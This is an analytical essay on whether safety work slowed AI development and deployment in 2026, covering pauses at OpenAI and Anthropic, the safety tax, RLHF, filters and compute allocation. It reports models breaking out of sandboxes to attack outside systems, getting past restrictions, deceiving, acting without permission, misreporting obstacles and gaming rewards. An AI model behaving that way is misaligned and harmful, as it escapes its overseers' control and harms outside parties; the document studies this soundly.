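The delay Amodei announced on 30 November affects pretraining, an earlier stage. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic will extend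 the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards and limited internal use of another.

| When in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Stated reason | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Too dangerous for the public | About four months | Hold ended in June |
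| By early summer | OpenAI | Internal use of a long-horizon model | Unwanted actions that tests had missed | Undisclosed | Limited access again before 20 July |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Security and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Resumed under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | At least 10 days, perhaps 38 | Restarted |
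| August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Possible Critical cyber capability | Several weeks | Release in September |
| Summer | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Alignment and security | Several weeks | Disclosed on 31 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Resumed without internet access |
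| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | Permanent | Base model available for later versions |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Protection of model weights, better alignment | At least six weeks | Start due in January 2027 |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | Below its safety standards | Open-ended | Still on hold when announced |

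Other developers had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a break-in by Meta's Muse during a test that the security firm Irregular ran, and three by Google's Gemini during a test of its hacking ability. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that he cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins only in September, four months after they happened and after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. An internal pause is easier to keep private than an attack on outside companies, so the table may well be missing some pauses.

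### Turning weeks into index points

For a rough upper estimate, suppose that a pause stops all of a company's progress and that the company would otherwise have advanced at the frontier's usual rate. The loss is then

points lost = 15 × days stopped / 365

The last column of the next table uses the rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

| Pause | Days | Index points lost | How much shorter the time horizon would be |
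|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 | 0.5 | 6% |
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | 14 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Both of these | 25 | 1.0 | 13% |
| OpenAI, September plus the longest possible hold on its largest run | 49 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Anthropic, November to January | 42 | 1.7 | 21% |

If a company stopped completely for six weeks, its model would have a horizon of about 12.6 hours instead of 16. It would reach 16 hours after another six weeks of normal progress.

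The true loss is probably smaller than the table's figures because no company paused all its work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and the two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning. If the paused work accounts for half of a company's progress, the figures halve. Researchers can also use the time to fix problems that would have spoiled a large run.

Rivals reduce the loss further, because whichever company is ahead sets the frontier. Suppose the leader stops for six weeks while a rival four weeks behind continues at the same pace. The frontier stands still for only four weeks, until the rival catches up. It loses about 1.2 points instead of 1.7, though the company that paused loses its lead. Mathur reports that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. That gap is longer than six weeks, so a six-week pause by a clear leader could delay the frontier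 by the full six weeks.

Research that builds on itself, however, raises the estimate. If progress later speeds up to 30 points a year, a company still running six weeks late will be 3.5 points behind where it would have been, because each week will bring more progress. The delay also lengthens if the late model would have helped with the company's other research. This matters more at Anthropic, where METR attributed most of the recent speed-up to AI's help with research. At OpenAI, Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, according to Exame.

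### Can anyone see the delays in the trend?

The best score on the index rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 15.7 points a year. If safety work delayed Astra by two weeks, the rate without that delay would have been about 16.3. That difference of 0.6 points a year is far too small to detect from a few models released at irregular intervals, so the trend is consistent with either a short delay or none.

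Astra appeared in early September, so its score can't reflect the later pauses. OpenAI's September pause could affect only models that came after it. The first model affected by Anthropic's pretraining delay won't appear before 2027.

The trend does rule out a large slowdown before September. If safety problems had halved the frontier's rate of progress for the six months before Astra's release, Astra would have scored about four points lower, unless something else had made up for it. The delay in releasing Mythos to customers doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic could keep using the model and learning from it in the meantime.

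OpenAI's continuing safety measures may delay progress more than its pauses do. If half of the computing that drives progress carries the 20% monitoring overhead, the total computing needed rises by 10%, so the same chips do about 9% less work. Over a year, that is equivalent to a 33-day stop, longer than the two pauses of 2026 combined. The true figure could be much lower, because progress does not fall in proportion to computing and the monitors will probably come to need less of it. A list of pauses leaves out this kind of delay, as well as the work that Anthropic's 100 or more reassigned employees would otherwise have done.

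### What the chips did instead

OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $137 million a day, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Leaving a fifth of that computing idle for 25 days would have wasted nearly $700 million, so a company has a strong reason to use the chips for other work.

Some of the computing went to safety. When OpenAI built its more secure environments in August, it moved safety and alignment jobs into them first. It also ran small training runs to gather evidence about how models behaved, and used models to simulate attacks on its own defences. During the September pause, the teams of agents trying to escape also needed computing. OpenAI has not said how much computing went to each of these uses, and it may also have used chips from the paused jobs to serve customers.

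The large August run is the clearest example so far of safety limiting training. OpenAI said the planned run was waiting for better safeguards and more evidence of alignment, and did not mention a chip shortage. It restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. This meets the test for a binding constraint, though only for one stage of development at one company.

It is easier to trace where Anthropic's staff went than how it used its chips. Many of the first employees it moved came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, so the delay slowed work on capability by more than its length suggests. Anthropic still kept releasing products. Tech Trenches notes that it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month when pretraining of its next model was originally due to start.

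### Was it just bad security?

Dan Guido, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits, called the Hugging Face incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI's own tests largely support him. The company replayed the incident and concluded that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented it. The September escape also began with a configuration error. On this view, OpenAI stopped because its test environments were insecure, and the pauses are little evidence of whether alignment is holding back AI.

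How the pauses ended fits his explanation well. OpenAI isolated its jobs better, patched its software, restricted internet access and resumed work within weeks. Nobody solved alignment in that time. If security engineering causes most of the delays, a developer can shorten them by hiring security engineers and keeping its safeguards on.

AI Central adds that the laws proposed after the incident, such as independent audits and a duty of care for developers, don't address faulty sandboxes and would favour large companies that can afford to comply. Even if that is correct, it is little evidence of why OpenAI paused, because the company's own August measures mostly covered isolation, network access and monitoring.

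But a badly secured environment only causes harm if the model inside exploits it. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may have done so well partly because it recognised the test, but a difference that large suggests that the model's behaviour matters as well as the security of its environment. The long-horizon model also counts against Guido's explanation, because it got past restrictions during monitored internal use, when OpenAI had not switched off its safeguards for a test.

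More capable models also make the engineering harder. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that developers train these systems to be very persistent, so they may find undesirable ways around obstacles. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they reached the edge of a sandbox. A sandbox that held them might not hold a model that keeps trying for hours. Poor security explains why OpenAI had to stop when it did, and the models' persistence helps explain why it had to stop twice in one summer.

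### Or was the model just not good enough?

Altman told CNBC that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. Software companies often drop disappointing versions. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it could skip one without much trouble.

The commercial and safety explanations overlap, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or uses tools without permission. Even a company that cared only about sales would have a reason to hold such a model back. So the cancellation is good evidence that alignment problems can stop a release, but weak evidence that OpenAI would give up money for safety. Mowshowitz considered the reasons for the decision compelling and, on balance, good news. He pointed out that the release cycle had become too fast anyway.

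However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though that model also reported obstacles less honestly than GPT-6 Astra did. Being less honest in one respect doesn't automatically stop a model's release. OpenAI weighs how bad the problem is against what the model can do, as it would with an ordinary defect.

### The timing of the announcements

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so critics could argue that OpenAI wanted investors to think it was late because it was careful. Altman told TIME in August that OpenAI had made missteps and had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pretraining. ThePrint also describes a series of senior departures and says that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue, with more than $65 billion against roughly $40 billion.

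OpenAI's lag in pretraining doesn't explain the pauses very well, because it mainly stopped reinforcement learning and the use of its models for research. The July and September pauses also each followed a specific security failure, and the victim of the first detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI took responsibility. Pausing hurts a company more when a rival is already ahead than when it has a comfortable lead. Altman and Brockman later said that the September pause had really harmed OpenAI's competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI did have a commercial reason to prevent another attack, which could have damaged its planned share sale, but that would be a reason to take the safety problem seriously.

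The commercial explanation fits Anthropic's November delay better. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. The company listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay as a safety measure 11 days later. Its shares rose about 7% that morning. Some funds had to buy the shares that day because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement.

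The share prospectus is evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and it listed the decision among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, which is why Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the company was disguising a shortage of chips or data as caution.

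Anthropic's motives aren't clear from its record. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. The six-week delay could have been a sincere precaution that Anthropic also found useful to publicise. Among the year's training delays, it is the longest of known length and the one for which outsiders have the least evidence about the cause.

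## Does safety work slow deployment or make it possible?

The weeks a company loses to a safety pause are fairly easy to count. The calculation should also include the sales it makes only because its model is safe enough to sell, though these are much harder to count.

The safety tax usually means the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes from building a system safely rather than unsafely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, think lost performance is often the main part of it. A higher tax gives developers a stronger reason to skip safety measures. Their extreme example is a plan to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which would prevent catastrophes but is useless as a safety plan because so many people would gain by ignoring it.

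We can write the tax as a share of value:

safety tax = 1 − (value of the safe version / value of what the developer would release otherwise)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unguarded model would earn $100 million, and safeguards reduce this to $92 million because they use computing power and refuse some harmless requests. The tax is 8%. Now suppose the developer's own rules allow it to sell the unguarded model only to a few vetted partners, who would pay $20 million. The tax becomes 1 − 92/20, or −360%, because the same safeguards are being compared with a different alternative. Two people who disagree about whether safety slows deployment may have different alternatives in mind.

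The tax can also be negative because training that makes a model behave better sometimes makes it more useful.

### Training on human preferences

The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three steps. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, the model writes several answers to each of many new requests, people rank them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and it predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

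1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

For example, if answer A scores 1.73 points higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 85% of the time. Finally, the developer trains the main model with rewards for high scores and a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Without that penalty, the model tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3, which until then had learned only to predict text, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's instructions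 included a few worked examples. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

This was a large negative tax. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it launched later that year. Pachocki calls the method key to training early AI assistants. Dung and Mai describe RLHF as a default ingredient of many language models. They point out that companies have commercial reasons to use it, since it makes models more helpful and stops them from insulting customers.

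But people compared how the models answered the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers were sending, so the experiment measured only how well the models did what they were asked. It didn't show that the small model knew more than the large one, or that either would be safe with dangerous abilities. In Pachocki's terms, this was mostly progress on goal alignment, while his long-term worry is value alignment.

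Later work found that RLHF's effect on performance depends on the model and on what one measures. InstructGPT itself did somewhat worse on standard language tests, and its developers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF made small models worse on many tests but left larger ones as good or better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it. However, the later training made the model's confidence a much poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Human raters also sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. A company that looked only at exam scores would miss the loss of reliable confidence, which matters to customers who need to know when to distrust the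 model.

### Cheap methods tend to fail together

Developers will voluntarily adopt a safety method that pays for itself, but the cheap methods have similar weaknesses. Dung and Mai examined which conditions might make each of seven alignment methods fail. The cheapest were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a variant of RLHF in which AI supplies the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three could fail if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer turned out to be no easier than producing it.

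Two much more expensive methods avoid most of these problems. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, people break each hard task into easier pieces for weaker AI systems, then train the next system on the combined result. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be considerably less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and the human labour makes iterated amplification very costly. They doubt that private companies will pay for either method, because the companies would risk falling behind competitors.

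Overlapping weaknesses can cancel most of the benefit of combining methods. Suppose a developer uses ten safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is one in ten. Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on their judgement about each method rather than on experiments.

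If they are right, a low safety tax today is weak evidence that the tax on later models will be low. Today's low-tax methods could work for release after release, then fail on a later model. Safety would then seem to help deployment for years before becoming a limit on it.

### What a filter costs

The drawbacks of filters are easier to measure than those of training, because a developer can run the same model with and without them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to turn the list into a large set of sample requests and answers, and trained classifiers on the samples to block help with things like chemical weapons. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it but refused too many harmless requests. Compared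 with running the model unfiltered, the improved version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing.

Anthropic's successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens every exchange with a check that uses little computing and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the computing needed. If a company received a million harmless requests a day, the first system would add about 3,800 wrongful refusals, while the second would wrongly refuse about 500 in total. With a fixed number of chips, the first would leave 81% of the company's capacity for answering customers, and the second would leave 99%.

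So research removed nearly all of this part of the tax within about a year. OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring its research agents might shrink similarly. But monitors may not improve as fast as filters did, because a request for a nerve agent is easier to recognise than an AI agent quietly exceeding its instructions over several hours.

A stricter filter inconveniences users more because it blocks more harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent blocked requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to the research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. TechSpot reports that the company deliberately tuned the filters to block too much and acknowledged that some harmless questions would go to the older model.

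Most users were still much better off. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by four points even with the fallback in place. The next-best model was Opus 4.8, which is also the fallback. If one session in 20 falls back to Opus 4.8 and those sessions are typical, users keep 95% of the improvement.

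But the sessions that trigger the filters belong disproportionately to people who work in security or biology, and some of them may lose most of what the new model could do for them. OpenAI also split access to GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI planned to limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. Pachocki thinks there is only a short time to use the best models to make critical systems more secure. The restriction does harm whenever it keeps a defender from getting access during that time, and the average refusal rate doesn't measure that harm.

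Not every restriction is a safety measure. Fortune (2026) reported on a backlash after Anthropic silently downgraded some requests to Fable 5. The company changed course but continued to downgrade some of them, partly because its terms forbid customers to use the model to build competing AI systems. It also cited national security, since it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. A user who gets a weaker answer can't easily tell which of these reasons applies, and people may blame safety for restrictions that come from commercial policy.

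### One model, two releases

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show how safeguards can allow a wider release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reserves Mythos for approved users. For the previous version, these users were partners in its Glasswing security programme, the US government and approved biology researchers.

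Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months on safety grounds. When it then released Fable 5, it told business customers that the safeguards "allow us to share this intelligence more broadly". By this account, the release would have been very small without the safeguards, so they greatly expanded deployment.

The account is plausible, since a company that had already withheld the model once could have kept withholding it. But lower costs may also have contributed to the timing of the June release, because a cheaper model is easier to offer to millions of people. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which Forrester called the most expensive major model, and Anthropic has said that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply.

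The example also shows the difference between a safety requirement and safety work. Anthropic's requirement kept the model from the public until work on safeguards allowed its release. If a requirement is fixed, better safety work brings the release forward. For a company with no requirement, the same work would take resources without speeding up the release, because the company would have released the model in February anyway. So whether safeguards speed deployment depends on whether the company really would have waited without them, and outsiders can rarely test a claim about its intentions.

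### The safeguard that customers rejected

One of the safeguards on Fable 5 put customers off. Anthropic wanted to keep all traffic for 30 days so that it could detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. It promised to log any human access to the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train on it. According to Forrester, the rule overrode earlier agreements in which Anthropic had promised some customers that it would keep none of their data.

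A bank or hospital may have legal duties that make it hard to accept a data retention requirement, however good the reason for it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses complained they could not easily use Anthropic's most capable models with sensitive information. OpenAI was already offering to keep no data. In early September, less than three months after introducing the requirement, Anthropic dropped it.

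Its replacement keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system as a way to combine privacy with misuse detection, and reports that more than 100 customers helped develop it, including public bodies and companies in finance, healthcare and law. If it works, customers who refused the first version of the safeguard will be able to use the model.

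But Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention immediately, while it planned to phase in the system from the autumn. Until the system is in place, Anthropic presumably can't search those customers' past traffic for slow or scattered misuse, though its filters still check requests as they arrive. Customer demand therefore led to a better safeguard, but also to weaker protection until that safeguard is ready.

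### What do business customers pay for?

Amodei has long argued that safety helps sell AI models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, investing in safety should help a company gain customers.

Anthropic was more cautious when it wrote for investors. In its prospectus, the company described the returns on its safety spending as unclear, according to a Reuters review, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). It believed that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI but gave no figures showing that this had happened. It attributed customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models, and described continuous releases as inherent to staying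 at the frontier. A prospectus has to disclose risks, so some caution is normal. Still, a company with good evidence that safety brings in customers would have had good reason to show it to prospective shareholders.

The complaints about Fable 5 are better evidence of what customers want than either statement, because customers were reacting to a real product. They objected to losing control of their data and to getting a weaker model without being told. So security concerns do limit some business use of AI, because companies need to know who can read what they send. This fits Altman's observation that data access and compliance hold firms back. Reliability matters too, because people spend time checking an agent's work.

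None of these customers was asking for protection from a model that might escape its developer's control. A customer who suffers from a leak or a false report has a reason to pay for a fix, but a cyberattack by somebody else's agent mostly harms other people. Customers can therefore reward a company for safety that protects them while paying it very little for safety that protects others.

Anthropic's revenue has grown fast, but that growth does not prove that customers are paying for safety. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, a rise of about 146%.

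Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when most of the data-retention dispute took place. Mowshowitz lists the dispute among the causes, along with disappointment over several Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip. Neither the faster growth in the first half of the year nor the slowdown shows whether safety attracts customers or drives them away, because the quality of Anthropic's and its rivals' models changed at the same time.

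There is a better way to find out. The retention rule changed the terms only for organisations that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep no data. Anthropic could compare how their use of its best models changed in June and again in September with the change among its other customers over the same weeks:

effect of the rule = change among affected customers − change among the others

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a good release from OpenAI, would not change the difference between them. That difference would measure the commercial cost of one safeguard, but it would not show whether customers choose Anthropic because they trust it more. To test that, Anthropic would have to vary something about safety that customers can see while keeping the model's abilities the same.

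### Is it safety work or capability work?

Some work counts as both safety and capabilities research, which makes it hard to say how much safety work slows progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*. They collected many language models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and used a statistical method to find the single measure that explained most of the differences between the models. They treated this measure as general capability and checked how closely the models' scores on safety tests followed it.

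Scores on many safety tests closely followed general capability. More capable models scored higher on common tests of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a larger model. On other safety tests, sycophancy did not simply improve with capability, and dangerous knowledge increased with it. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on the safety properties that general progress won't improve by itself.

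The strong correlations could mean that more capable models are somewhat safer without extra safety work, or that some safety tests mostly measure knowledge. A model can score well on an ethics test because it knows what people consider right, without being any more inclined to act on it. A correlation across models also can't show that a particular piece of safety work sped up a release, since a better model would have scored higher with or without that work.

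Pachocki, writing as a developer, says that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". RLHF produced useful assistants, and researchers could read a model's chain of thought only after they had built models that reason in writing. If that pattern continues, a company that slowed capability research might also slow some safety research.

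OpenAI is counting on the connection to continue. Pachocki thinks the company could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but the company prioritizes automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of making later systems safe. If this succeeds, each more capable model will help make the next one safe to deploy, and safety will become less of a bottleneck as capability rises. But alignment is much harder to score than most skills, so an automated researcher could produce many promising results and leave people to decide which to believe.

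### Who gives up the chips?

Safety work needn't delay capability, even when it clearly takes resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models a developer that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. The risks in the model are assumed, so its results are not evidence about what companies have done.

In the starting case, capability research gets 50% of the computing, safety 5% and customers 45%. The period covered begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends, 18 months later, when it outperforms top human experts. Total computing doubles every six months, and the pace of research depends on how much of it research gets:

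pace = (research productivity of the current model) × √(research share × total computing)

The pace of progress scales with the square root of research computing, so halving research's share of computing reduces the pace at any given moment to about 71% of what it would otherwise be. Because total computing keeps growing, this delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

Gan then asks who should give up computing for extra safety research. If customers do, they get less service in the meantime, but every new capability arrives on its original date because research continues at the same pace. If the computing comes from research instead, customers keep their share, but every later capability arrives late. The table shows both cases with the safety share raised to 14.8%. Gan chose that share as the most that customers could provide at a constant rate for an 11.5% loss of service. The last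 row comes from putting the same share into his formula.

| Who gives up computing | Research share | Safety share | Customer share | Months to the end | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 | None |
| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 18 | 11.5% less service until then |
| Capability research | 40.2% | 14.8% | 45% | 19.2 | Better models arrive up to 1.2 months late |

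In this model, a large increase in safety research can slow the deployment of AI without slowing its development. Safety work slows development only to the extent that it takes resources from capability research. Anthropic's November decision to move staff out of its training teams is an example, though the resource was people rather than chips.

Nearly tripling the safety share does not triple what safety research achieves. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting share would happen without any dedicated computing, for example because staff study models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. The total rises by a factor of

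½ + ½ × √(14.8/5) ≈ 1.36

When the developer does more of this work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less pessimistic starting assumption. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He does not present any of these figures as estimates of the real risk.

Whether safety work should take computing from customer service alone or from research too depends mainly on how much of the research computing customers can use once the period ends. If they can use all of it straight away, finishing late hurts them a lot, and they are better off giving up some service now. If they can't use it, delay matters less and research should contribute too. A developer that spends most of its computing on research also loses less by slowing down. In Gan's baseline, once research takes more than 64% of computing,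 it should contribute regardless of how much of that computing customers can use later.

Anthropic may already be above that level. Gan calculates from its accounts that at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 was for paying customers, leaving at least 73% for research, internal use and free users. Because that 73% includes free users, the research share could still be below 64%. Wang and Soni report that safety work took about 6% of research computing in a sample week in July. If that week was typical, safety used at most about 4% of the company's total computing, and doubling it would require about another 4%, wherever Anthropic took it from.

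Gan leaves out money and competition between companies, and takes the growth of computing as given. He also assumes that an AI model's value to customers depends only on its capability and on how much computing they get, so a more honest model is worth no more to them. His analysis therefore can't show whether safety pays for itself, because it assumes that customers won't pay extra for it.

Gan also considers safety work that advances capability. In that case, the extra research causes less delay and burdens customers less, so the developer can do more of it. A planner who knew in advance whether safety work had this side effect could divide computing much better. At the baseline budget, that knowledge would reduce the worst-case avoidable risk of catastrophe by as much as 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not reduce that risk at all,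 given the other possibilities Gan considers. This is another reason to find out which safety work is separate from capability work.

### Which safety work slows deployment?

Safety work is most likely to speed deployment when it fixes a fault that customers notice. RLHF did this, and training a model to report its mistakes honestly should do the same. Research that makes a required safeguard cheaper or more accurate also helps, as Anthropic's work on newer classifiers did. A developer that cared only about sales would still have a reason to do both kinds of work.

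Other work, such as running millions of tests, almost inevitably slows a release. A long evaluation may still save time overall if it catches a fault before a million people depend on the model. A method such as Scientist AI would slow deployment much more, because it would give customers a less capable system.

For much of the rest, the effect depends on circumstances that have little to do with the safety work itself.

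| Kind of safety work | Effect on deployment | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions and report honestly | Usually speeds it | Whether customers can see the improvement |
| Cheaper, more accurate filters and monitors | Speeds it where a safeguard is already required | Whether the developer would otherwise wait |
| Longer tests and more demanding safety cases | Usually slows it | How many faults they catch before release |
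| Very different, less capable kinds of AI | Slows it | How much performance they give up |
| Restricted access to dangerous abilities | Either | Whether the alternative is a full release or none |
| Keeping records to detect misuse | Either | Who holds the data |
| Alignment research on a large scale | Either | Whether customers or capability research give up the chips |

A developer that follows only its commercial interest will do plenty of the work in the first row and little of the work in the third and fourth. The overall safety tax could therefore look small or negative only because companies have not done the expensive work.

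## If safety is the limit, is that good news?

If safety limits AI progress, a company that wants to earn more from AI has to make it safer first. Many people in the industry find that reassuring, but some philosophers and safety researchers who accept the same premise are alarmed.

### The optimistic argument

Optimists argue that nobody can sell or use an unsafe system for long. Customers won't trust it with valuable work, and if they do, regulators or the developer's own board will step in. A company therefore can't earn money from a capable but unsafe model until someone makes it safe. On this view, profit pays for safety research, each advance in safety makes more capability usable, and companies hold back systems that are too dangerous to handle until somebody learns to handle them.

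The case for good news combines two hopes, that companies will pay for safety and that they will delay releasing dangerous systems. Either could come true without the other. A company might spend heavily on fixing the problems its customers notice and still release a model with worse problems that customers miss.

*Want to win the AGI race?* (Aschenbrenner, 2023), an essay by a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, contains an early version of the argument. Aschenbrenner wrote that the binding constraint on deploying AGI "could well be your ability to align your AGI". His argument relied less on demand from customers than on public alarm. In February 2020 hardly anyone in America seemed worried about covid, and a few weeks later the country locked down. He expected the reaction to AI to be just as sudden and clumsy, and perhaps too cautious, which would make a convincing alignment method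 even more valuable.

This works even if the reaction isn't certain. Suppose a model would earn $100 billion, and there is a 50% chance that doubts about its safety will block its release. A method that removed those doubts would then be worth up to $50 billion. But Aschenbrenner added the condition that the method be clear enough for a broad consensus that it worked. He doubted that people would accept "probably not" when they asked whether a superhuman system would go haywire. OpenAI released Astra after testers said they could not determine whether it was safe, which suggests that companies can sometimes release a model without such a consensus.

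*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a post from the AI research assistant company Elicit, defines an "alignment windfall" as an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months. One example is training on human feedback. A volunteer who tested an early GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral", and it once suggested assassinations as a way to slow AI progress, so OpenAI could hardly have sold that version. The post's most developed example is Elicit's own product, which splits each research task into small steps that are easier to supervise. Elicit's users stake their reputations on its answers, so the company sees making the product trustworthy and making it valuable as the same task.

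Altman sounded similarly hopeful in September. "It has all gone quite well so far," he told Axios, adding that the challenge grows as models improve, but the tools for meeting it improve too. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and careful ones succeed commercially.

Even some people who want a pause think safety and prosperity go together. In July 2026, Semafor reported on Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to stop frontier research for a couple of years. Its reporter concluded that safety and rapid economic growth "can be the same thing", since existing models could drive years of innovation in the meantime. This differs from the optimistic argument, in which growth comes from new models that safety work has made usable.

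### Barak's four graphs

The best evidence for optimism is that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who does alignment research at OpenAI, made this point in a March 2026 post on Windows on Theory. He illustrated it with four sketched graphs, which he called fake because they show his intuitions rather than data.

Barak saw capability rising exponentially, perhaps faster recently because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Alignment was improving too on several measures, including how well models follow the written specification for their behavior, but he thought it wasn't improving enough for the higher stakes. Models were still sometimes dishonest, still found ways to earn rewards without doing the task, and could still be manipulated into misbehaving.

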